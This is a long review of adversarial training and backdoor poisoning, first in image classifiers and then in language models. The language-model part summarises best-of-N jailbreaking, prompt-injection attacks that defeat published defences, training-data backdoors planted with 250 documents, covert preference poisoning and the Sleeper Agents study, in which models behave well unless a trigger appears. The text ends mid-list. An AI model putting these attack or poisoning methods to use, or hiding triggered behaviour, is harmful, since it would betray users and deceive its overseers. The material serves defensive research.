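In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a sticker in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images. These images all came from the class that the attacker wanted the network to output, and they kept their correct labels. On ImageNet, the 5% can't be a share of the whole training set, because one class holds only about 0.1% of the images. The sticker covered 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet.

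They then trained one network normally and one adversarially, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. Attack success is the share of stickered test images that the network wrongly assigns to the attacker's class.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
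| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training also made smaller attacks more successful. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of a one-pixel sticker from 31.1% to 69.8%. When only 1% of the images had the original sticker, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%.

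Weng and colleagues explain this by the features each network learns. Adversarial training discourages fragile features, so the network relies more on large, stable ones, and the sticker is a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly. If the sticker raises a colour value from 100 to 228, the attacks used in training can lower it by only 8 steps, to 220, so the sticker remains a good clue. Adversarial training also made another of their triggers more successful. This trigger sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, which people hardly notice. The same explanation applies, because setting a channel to zero can change a value by much more than 8 steps.

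In the paper's results, robustness to evasion and vulnerability to backdoors don't always rise together. Adding layers that remove noise from a network's features, without adversarial training, raised backdoor attack success on CIFAR-10 to 99.6% but left accuracy under PGD at 0%. On MNIST, the same layers combined with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under PGD and only 20.8% backdoor attack success, close to the ordinary network's 17.2%. NeurIPS (2020) objected to the paper's framing for a similar reason in its meta-review. It interpreted the results as showing that robust networks rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers on correctly labelled images more easily, which is a narrower finding than a general trade-off.

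### Filtering the data and removing the trigger

Weng and colleagues also claim that adversarial training weakens defences that filter poisoned images out of the training set, and strengthens a defence that removes the trigger afterwards. Their experiments can't establish either claim, because they compared ordinary training on falsely labelled poison with adversarial training on correctly labelled poison.

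They tested two filters that look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activations, using CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. With false labels and ordinary training, 82% of the images that the first filter removed were poisoned, as were 100% of those that the second removed. With correct labels and adversarial training, the figures were 50% and 48%. That is no better than removing images from the target class at random, since the poisoned 5% of the training set makes up half of that class. But the correct labels alone might explain the failure, because a truck with a sticker probably produces activations similar to those of other trucks in any network.

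The removal method, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained network, then fine-tunes the network on images that contain this trigger but have labels from all classes. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it lowered attack success from 99.7% to 39.3% in a network trained ordinarily on false labels, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in a network trained adversarially on correct labels. The second result is useful to anyone who suspects this kind of backdoor in an adversarially trained network. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training would require a test that uses the same labels in both cases.

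### A faint trigger with false labels

Adversarial training removed a backdoor in an experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021). The poisoned MNIST digits had false labels and a faint X in the corner as the trigger. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the perturbation limit used in training.

The attack succeeded essentially every time against ordinary networks when between 5% and 30% of the training set was poisoned. Adversarial training kept its success rate at or below 5% when the attacker's label was 0. The highest success rate for any of the ten digits was 6%, with 30% of the data poisoned.

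The false labels help the defender. Suppose the attacker adds the X to a 7 and labels it 0. Adversarial training requires the label 7 for everything within 0.3 of a clean 7, which includes that 7 with an X on it. The network can't satisfy both requirements, so if it learns the label 7, it gets the poisoned images wrong in training. The measurements fit this closely. The adversarially trained network got 2% of the training labels wrong on clean data, and 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% wrong when 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the data were poisoned. A developer who expected an error of about 2% would have good reason to inspect the data.

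Manoj and Blum prove more generally that if the learner knows which triggers are possible, has enough data and can fully minimise the loss under attack, then either the resulting classifier resists the backdoor or the high training loss reveals the poison. Nobody can guarantee that minimisation for a neural network, so the evidence for networks is experimental.

They also explain why backdoors are possible, using a quantity called memorization capacity. This is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily while still handling ordinary inputs correctly. Suppose the corner pixel is black in every ordinary image. A linear classifier can then give that pixel any weight without losing accuracy, so an attacker can use the pixel as a trigger. More generally, if images have *d* values but ordinary ones occupy a flat subspace of only *s* dimensions,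 the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. In their framework, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the capacity for the permitted triggers is at least one. Adversarial training removes some of the classifier's freedom to label unusual inputs arbitrarily, because it fixes the label in every direction around an image, but only within the perturbation budget.

### Training against simulated poisons

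Ordinary adversarial training simulates an evasion attack. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, simulate a poisoning attack instead. Each training step works as follows:

1. Split a batch at random into "poisons" and "targets", and choose a wrong label for the targets.
2. Alter the poisons slightly, so that training on them would push the network towards the wrong label for the targets.
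3. Train on both groups with their original labels.

One of the attacks tested makes small changes to training images so that the network responds to a patch the attacker adds at test time. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from 55.6% to 24.8% when it simulated the same attack, and to 3.3% when it simulated a stronger one.

Ordinary adversarial training worked as well as Geiping and colleagues' method against a targeted attack, which tries to make the network mislabel one chosen photograph, but it reduced accuracy more. It lowered attack success from 100% to 5%, with 77.8% accuracy on clean images, while their method lowered it to 10%, with 88.6% accuracy. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the two methods differ by a single trial. A filter that clusters activations did better than either, stopping every attack with 91.3% accuracy, although this attack is easy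 for filters to catch.

Visible patches were harder to simulate. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 logo on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the attack succeeded 79.7% of the time. Searching for the most damaging patch at each training step took six hours instead of 17 minutes and left the success rate at 79.9%. This kind of search makes adversarial training effective against small pixel changes, but it didn't help here, probably because the worst patch is very hard to find. Pasting in random pieces of other training images, an existing technique called CutMix, lowered the success rate to 25.6% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

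### Training that moves pixels

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that spatial adversarial training does remove patch backdoors. This method moves pixels around to raise the loss, instead of changing their colours. In their main test, a 3 × 3 checkerboard appeared on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all correctly labelled.

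With L∞ training, raising the budget from 4/255 to 12/255 made the trigger more successful, as Weng and colleagues would expect, until it worked every time. At 16/255 its success fell close to zero, but clean accuracy was down to about 70%. Spatial training lowered the trigger's success from 100% to 3.0%, with 84.2% clean accuracy. Random distortions that lowered accuracy about as much left success at 45.0%, so part of the benefit comes from searching for damaging distortions.

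The results reversed for a trigger that covers the whole picture, a faint overlay of the cartoon character Hello Kitty. L∞ training with a budget of only 4/255 lowered the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels breaks up a small patch, so the network can't rely on it. A large, faint picture probably survives the same distortions.

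### Why the studies disagree

The table brings together the main results. "Pasted patches" refers to CutMix.

| Study | Trigger | Poisoned labels | Share poisoned | Changes used in training | Attack success, ordinary to defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 3 × 3 sticker | Correct | 5% | L∞, 8/255 | 64.1% to 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 × 3 checkerboard | Correct | 0.5% | L∞, 12/255 | 100% to 100% |
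| Gao and colleagues | 3 × 3 checkerboard | Correct | 0.5% | Spatial | 100% to 3.0% |
| Geiping and colleagues | 4 × 4 logo | Correct | 5% | Pasted patches | 79.7% to 25.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | Faint overlay | False | 5% | L∞, 4/255 | 98.5% to 4.6% |
| Manoj and Blum (MNIST) | Faint X | False | 5–30% | L∞, 0.3 | 100% to at most 6% |

Most of the disagreement can be explained by whether the changes used in training can spoil the trigger. Changes of 8/255 can't hide a bright sticker, but distortion can break it up. Training can also defeat a trigger that exceeds the budget. At the 10% opacity that Gao and colleagues seem to have used, the overlay can change a value by up to 25 steps, yet training with a budget of 4 steps defeated it. Small changes to thousands of pixels may together weaken a faint picture enough.

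False labels can help either the defence or the attack. If the attacks used in training can turn a clean image into its poisoned copy, the two labels conflict and the clean data can outweigh the poisoned data, as with the faint X. Otherwise false labels strengthen the backdoor, because the object in a poisoned image no longer matches the label and only the trigger predicts it. Gao and colleagues' 2023 journal version supports this second point. Spatial training needed a larger budget against falsely labelled patches, and even then it failed when 10% of the training set was poisoned. CutMix weakened the attack when labels were correct but did much worse when they were false, so Geiping and colleagues' good result with pasted patches may not hold for false labels.

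In these experiments, the kind of trigger mattered more than the share of poisoned data. L∞ adversarial training failed when 0.5% of the images carried a sticker, but succeeded when 30% carried a faint X.

### Defending against several triggers at once

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Gao and colleagues therefore combine spatial changes with L∞ changes of up to 2/255 in adversarial training. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell to 5.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. A method that repairs the network after training had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.2%) and an average attack success rate of 7.8%, but it needs a set of images known to be clean.

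Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against L∞ adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence for the defence, since the same attack never succeeded more than 49% of the time against ordinary training. A later, stronger test used *Grond*, a backdoor from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made three network designs much more accurate under PGD but did not lower the backdoor's success rate, so adversarial training does not always remove a backdoor with a subtle trigger.

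### Using evasion attacks to find the backdoor

An evasion attack on a network with a backdoor tends to change images in ways that act like the backdoor's trigger. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks without choosing a wrong label in advance. The wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the classes when the network was clean, but more than 40% of the attacked images received the backdoor's label when the network had one. Inside the network with the backdoor, these images also resembled images with the trigger more than they resembled adversarial examples made for a clean network.

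For a linear classifier, Niu and colleagues prove that the attack must point partly along the trigger. Let *P* be the trigger pattern, ℓ the number of poisoned images, *K* the number of classes and τ the margin by which the classifier separates the clean training images. If the attacker's change is *r* and its component along the trigger is *r<sub>P</sub>*, then under certain conditions on the margin and the budget

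$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}\ge\frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\,\ell^2|P|^4+\Big(\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}\Big)^2}}$$

With many poisoned images or a strong trigger, the right-hand side approaches 0.38. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Niu and colleagues' suggestion that the attack and the trigger are nearly the same. But 0.38 is still much higher than the value for a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, which would typically be less than 0.02.

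Their defence fine-tunes the network on its own adversarial examples with the correct labels. Because these examples resemble images with the trigger, the network stops linking the trigger to the attacker's label. A second round of fine-tuning, on unaltered images, restores clean accuracy. With a small clean dataset, the defence lowered the success rate of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.1% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2%.

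The full method works without a clean dataset. It starts with a sample of the poisoned training data and alternates between repairing the network and discarding images that the original and repaired networks classify differently. Against five kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate ended at 1.44% or lower, with clean accuracy between 92.0% and 94.1%. Once the backdoor is gone, the same fine-tuning becomes ordinary adversarial training, and Niu and colleagues report that resistance to evasion rose over successive rounds.

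This is consistent with the sticker experiment. Weng and colleagues trained their network on data in which the sticker predicted the label, so adversarial training encouraged it to learn the sticker. Niu and colleagues' method removes most of the poisoned images before fine-tuning, so the trigger is no longer useful for predicting the label.

Attackers can also use adversarial examples to make a backdoor harder to remove. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) tests this on a model that handles both images and text. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 10%. When the poisoned images also contained adversarial perturbations, the success rate stayed above 60%.

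Adversarial training may itself produce something like a backdoor. Fast versions use one-step attacks to save computation, but networks trained this way can suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) links this failure to a backdoor mechanism.

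### Robustness and backdoors can coexist in theory

The theory doesn't imply a universal trade-off either. Głuch and colleagues study backdoors that a model's owner plants deliberately as a watermark. The owner keeps a set of secret inputs on which the model gives wrong answers, and anyone whose model gives the same wrong answers has probably copied it. They prove that every classification task that can be learned has at least one of the following:

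- a watermark that others can neither detect nor remove
- a defence that either classifies an attacker's inputs well or recognises that it is under attack
- a transferable attack, whose inputs look like ordinary data but fool every defender with comparable computing power

The proof treats watermarking as a game between the owner and someone trying to remove the watermark. To win, the remover must answer the secret inputs correctly or recognise them as a test. A strategy that does this reliably can also serve as a defence against adversarial inputs. If no such strategy exists, the task has a watermark or a transferable attack. The watermark only has to withstand removers with roughly the square root of the computation needed to learn the task, so a remover with more computation might still succeed.

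The "at least one" condition allows a task to have both a watermark and a defence. Głuch and colleagues construct such tasks, although the watermark is secure only against opponents with very little computing power. So a task can allow both a robust model and a hidden backdoor, and robustness to evasion doesn't by itself show whether a model has a backdoor.

Głuch and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and others, who showed how to use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. Nobody with realistic computing power could tell the altered classifier from the original. Głuch and colleagues add that randomized smoothing may remove such backdoors without detecting them, presumably because the noise destroys the exact pattern that a signature depends on.

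## Language models: varied prompts, attacks and poisoned text

Random variation, deliberate attacks and poisoned training data all cause failures in language models too. A model that refuses a harmful request may answer if someone repeats it with enough random variations, much as an image classifier can label a clean photograph correctly but mislabel some noisy copies of it. Adversarial training is harder to apply to text than to images because text has no close equivalent of the perturbation budget, which defines the changes an image classifier should withstand.

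### Text has no perturbation budget

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A red value in a photograph can change from 120 to 121, but there is no such small step between tokens. Deleting "not" from an instruction reverses it, while a complete rewrite may keep its meaning. So a norm and an ε can't define the set of prompts that a model should treat alike, and robust accuracy has no direct equivalent for language models.

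Language models can also fail in more ways than by giving a wrong label. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training. Prompt injection threatens agents, which are models that read files and websites and act on a user's behalf. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes an attacker who puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, such as an email. The agent may then send a file or make a payment that the user never asked for.

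Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of requests or tasks on which it works. They often use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model also makes errors.

### Repeating a request with random variations

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how often an attacker can succeed by repetition alone. They made up to 10,000 random but readable variations of each of 159 harmful requests, and counted the attack on a request as a success if any variation produced a harmful answer. The variations didn't depend on the model's weights or its earlier answers, so the method is closer to adding noise than to PGD.

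Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once without variation. The attack success rate rose to 41% with 100 variations and 78% with 10,000. With 10,000 variations, the rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question many times can also produce a harmful answer. But over 500 attempts on three models, varied requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unvaried ones. When a successful variation was tried again, it worked only about 20% of the time. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, gives an adversarial example the same wrong label every time.

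The success rate grew in a regular way with the number of attempts, *N*. Writing ASR for the attack success rate averaged over all requests, Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx aN^{-b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between models. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

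### Where the power law comes from

The power law is surprising because the success rate on any single request should rise much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests in Hughes and colleagues' data. They attribute the slower overall growth to differences between requests.

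Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time on half of the requests and 0.01% of the time on the rest. After 100 attempts, the attack has worked on 63% of the easier requests and 1% of the harder ones, or 32% overall. After 10,000, it has worked on nearly all of the easier ones and 63% of the harder ones, or 82% overall. If some requests are always harder still, the average keeps rising slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *b* arises when the density of requests with success probability *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup> near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law because it had no hard requests: the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts.

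The same arithmetic applies to images. If a network mislabels one in every thousand noisy copies of a photograph, the chance of at least one error among 1,000 copies is 63%. For images, the half-space formula can also convert the error rate in noise into a predicted distance to the nearest adversarial example. This doesn't work for reworded text, which has no distance to use in such a formula.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) comes closer to the image case by adding Gaussian noise to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts tokens into. The noisy embeddings don't correspond to any text. The experiments covered five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how often noise produced a harmful answer rather than the distance to the nearest one, so they don't test the half-space formula.

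Biroli disputes the power law. If *e*<sup>−*E*</sup> is the success rate of a single attempt on a given request, the values of *E* roughly follow a bell curve across requests, and

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-N e^{-E})\big]$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *E* had a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. An attempt therefore succeeds about 1.2% of the time on a typical request, and 0.2% of the time on one a standard deviation harder. Very hard requests are rarer under this distribution than a power law implies, so the attacker's failure rate falls faster as *N* grows. This may explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack worked best.

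*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation for the departures from a power law, in which weak attacks produce a power law and strong ones make the remaining failures fall exponentially. Biroli thinks the reported switch to an exponential could simply result from testing a limited number of requests, since every finite list has a hardest one. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for Llama 3 8B also supports this interpretation.

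### Random and expert-guided attacks

Directed attacks work better than random ones on language models, as they do on image classifiers, but the best guidance often comes from people. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons.

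Random assembly produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Expert guidance produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini from half as many attacks, which is about 12 and 26 times as many per attack. Neither method produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The four models rank in the same order under both methods. This resembles Ford and colleagues' finding that image networks that make fewer errors on noisy images tend to have adversarial examples farther from the original images. But four models is a very small sample, and the random attacks combined known jailbreak techniques, so they were much more targeted than Gaussian noise.

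A model's resistance to one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adjust the request after a refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.7% with single prompts and 24.7% in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1% to 73.3%, while for Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The ranking of the models also changed, so a developer who tested only single prompts could choose a model that is more vulnerable in conversations.

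### Twelve defences under adapted attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack not designed for the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

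The defences were of several kinds, and none withstood the new attacks:

- **Added instructions:** Two defences that remind the model of the user's task allowed as few as 1% of known injections to succeed, but more than 95% of adapted ones.
- **Training on attacks:** MetaSecAlign went from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed every time.
- **Filters:** Adapted attacks passed three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
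- **Hidden checks:** MELON runs the model a second time on a disguised task to see whether it takes the same actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this defence and 95% with it.

Carlini and Wagner had broken ten detectors of adversarial images in much the same way eight years earlier. Attacks on text differ mainly in how attackers search. For images, following the gradient works better than anything a person could do by hand. With text, a gradient computed in embedding space may point to a location that matches no token, and changing one word can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable and relied more on automated searches that rewrite the text directly. On a selected set of tasks, one such search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest together succeeded on every task.

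Text has no equivalent of PGD, so a low attack success rate is harder to interpret than a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, because it may come from a good defence or a poor search. Random variation is an easy extra check, but passing it is weak evidence of a good defence. Hughes and colleagues' random variations succeeded on 52% of requests against Circuit Breakers, compared with 94% against a similar model without it. Someone who ran only that test would have thought the defence useful and missed that adapted attacks defeat it completely.

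### Prompt injection in late 2026

The newest models resist known injections much better. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of its own tests in December 2026. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate, 2.3% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

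Developers' own figures for their models are similar to the best of these. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which are hidden in material an agent reads (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). That figure is comparable with Gray Swan's only if the number of attempts is the same. If each attempt had a 2.87% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 35% of the time.

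Attempts are not independent in practice, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues give. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of first attempts in November 2025. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

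Software around the model can lower the success rate of attacks further. In a test of web browsing, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. When one safeguard scanned incoming text and another blocked risky actions, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A true success rate of about 2% could still produce that result.

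These scores are good evidence of progress against known attacks but less informative about new ones. Gray Swan's test contains 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on collections of known attacks. Dziemian's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026) reports that when 464 people attacked 13 leading models in a Gray Swan contest, every model failed at least sometimes. Models have improved since then, but only another contest of the same kind could show by how much.

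### Training on more attacks

Nasr and colleagues point out that the training-based defences they broke mostly relied on attacks collected in advance, an approach that had already failed to protect image classifiers. A text defence could generate new attacks during training, as adversarial training on images does, but its designers would still have to choose which attacks to include, because no perturbation budget defines the full set.

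Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how they ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, then retrained a copy of it on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. Against the worst of three unfamiliar attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11.

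The researchers think many of the attacks were rewordings of the same few tricks. The sample is small, but the larger collection also did worse in two of the other three comparisons. The result resembles Mirzaei and colleagues' finding that a detector's training outliers need to be varied as well as close to the familiar data.

The researchers' own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, known injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because they were easy to attack. The hardened model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), whereas making image models more robust usually lowers their accuracy.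 A filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections in one test, but the agent then finished only 16% of its users' tasks, because the filter discards the whole email or document and the agent loses the information in it.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Language models learn from large amounts of text collected from the public web, where attackers can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that text an attacker has to control to poison a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens.

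They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained three models for each setting, 72 in all, including some small ones trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models, and an increase of 50 is enough for people to notice the damage.

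In other tests, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well this second backdoor worked.

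This is very different from availability poisoning of images, where a small clean share of the training set restores most of the accuracy. The difference is probably that the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, so clean documents, however many there are, give the model no evidence about what should follow it. The experiments covered only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so a more complicated backdoor might need more examples.

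### A poison that filters cannot find

A filter can easily catch gibberish and strange trigger phrases, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made poisoned data that look ordinary. They instructed one model, the teacher, to favour a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom while giving short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable liking for it. The remaining answers seemed likely to teach a model only to be brief. However, other models fine-tuned on them named the target as their favourite far more often than models trained on clean answers, which almost never did.

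The poison survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the training data. In one defence, a language model given the target and the attack method found at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after fine-tuning on the defended data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
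|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the data | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Filter that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

No defence worked reliably, but some helped. Rewriting cut the rate for this model by more than half for three of the four targets, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. The classifier stopped the Stalin poison completely, but it had the unrealistic advantage of training on examples of the poison it had to find.

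Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models associate the same turns of phrase with the target, which would explain why data from one company's model can influence another's. Fowl and colleagues' poisoned photographs also worked on networks of different designs, probably because the networks shared fragile features. But adversarial training's guarantee against those photographs depends on a perturbation budget, so it doesn't extend to a paragraph whose clean version might use entirely different words.

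This poison's effect depends on its share of the data, unlike a backdoor that needs a fixed 250 documents. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The main experiments poisoned the entire fine-tuning set, so they don't show that a few web pages could do the same. This poison may differ from a backdoor because the model has to learn a faint tendency spread across many answers, which clean answers can dilute, rather than a rare trigger.

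The researchers also made a version in which mentions of Ronald Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were clean, and this version also survived rewriting and the informed filter. Asking a model about its preferences raised suspicion every time if the model had been trained on an ordinary pro-Reagan poison, and 30% of the time if it was clean. This check worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger.

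### Adversarial training of a model with a backdoor

If filters miss poisoned text, later safety training may not remove the backdoor it creates. Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) by giving language models backdoors that responded to triggers such as a date or a particular string. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The bad behaviour disappeared on those prompts but remained when the trigger was present, as the training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

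A developer who saw only the first result would think the backdoor was gone. As with the bright sticker on photographs, the training corrects the model only on inputs the search can find. A search for bad behaviour in text could turn up the trigger by chance, but an arbitrary string is very hard to find.

A backdoor can also be precise without adversarial training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned models mostly kept refusing harmful requests when a phrase only resembled the trigger, probably because the fine-tuning data contained as many refusals without the trigger as harmful answers with it.

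Later evidence on whether backdoors last is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they added them after the initial training on web text. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which gibberish backdoors planted during initial training survived two common kinds of safety training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In their own test, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. These results qualify the claim that backdoors persist, as do those of Draganov and colleagues, but neither group tested the sharpening effect, because neither tried adversarial training on a model with a backdoor.

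## One set of models scored on every measure

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) scored the same networks on six measures instead of the usual one or two: errors on clean images, errors on corrupted images, consistency, errors under attack, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images. The paper's training method, also called PixMix, beat ordinary training on all six but helped only a little against attacks. Larger comparisons published in 2025 found no consistent link between a network's robustness to attack and its robustness to corruption.

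### How PixMix alters a photograph

PixMix blends training photographs with intricate pictures that have nothing to do with the photograph's class. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals, which are patterns that repeat at different scales, and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images made to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. For each training photograph, PixMix works as follows:

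1. Half the time, apply a random standard alteration, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels. Otherwise leave the photograph alone.
2. Pick a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero to four.
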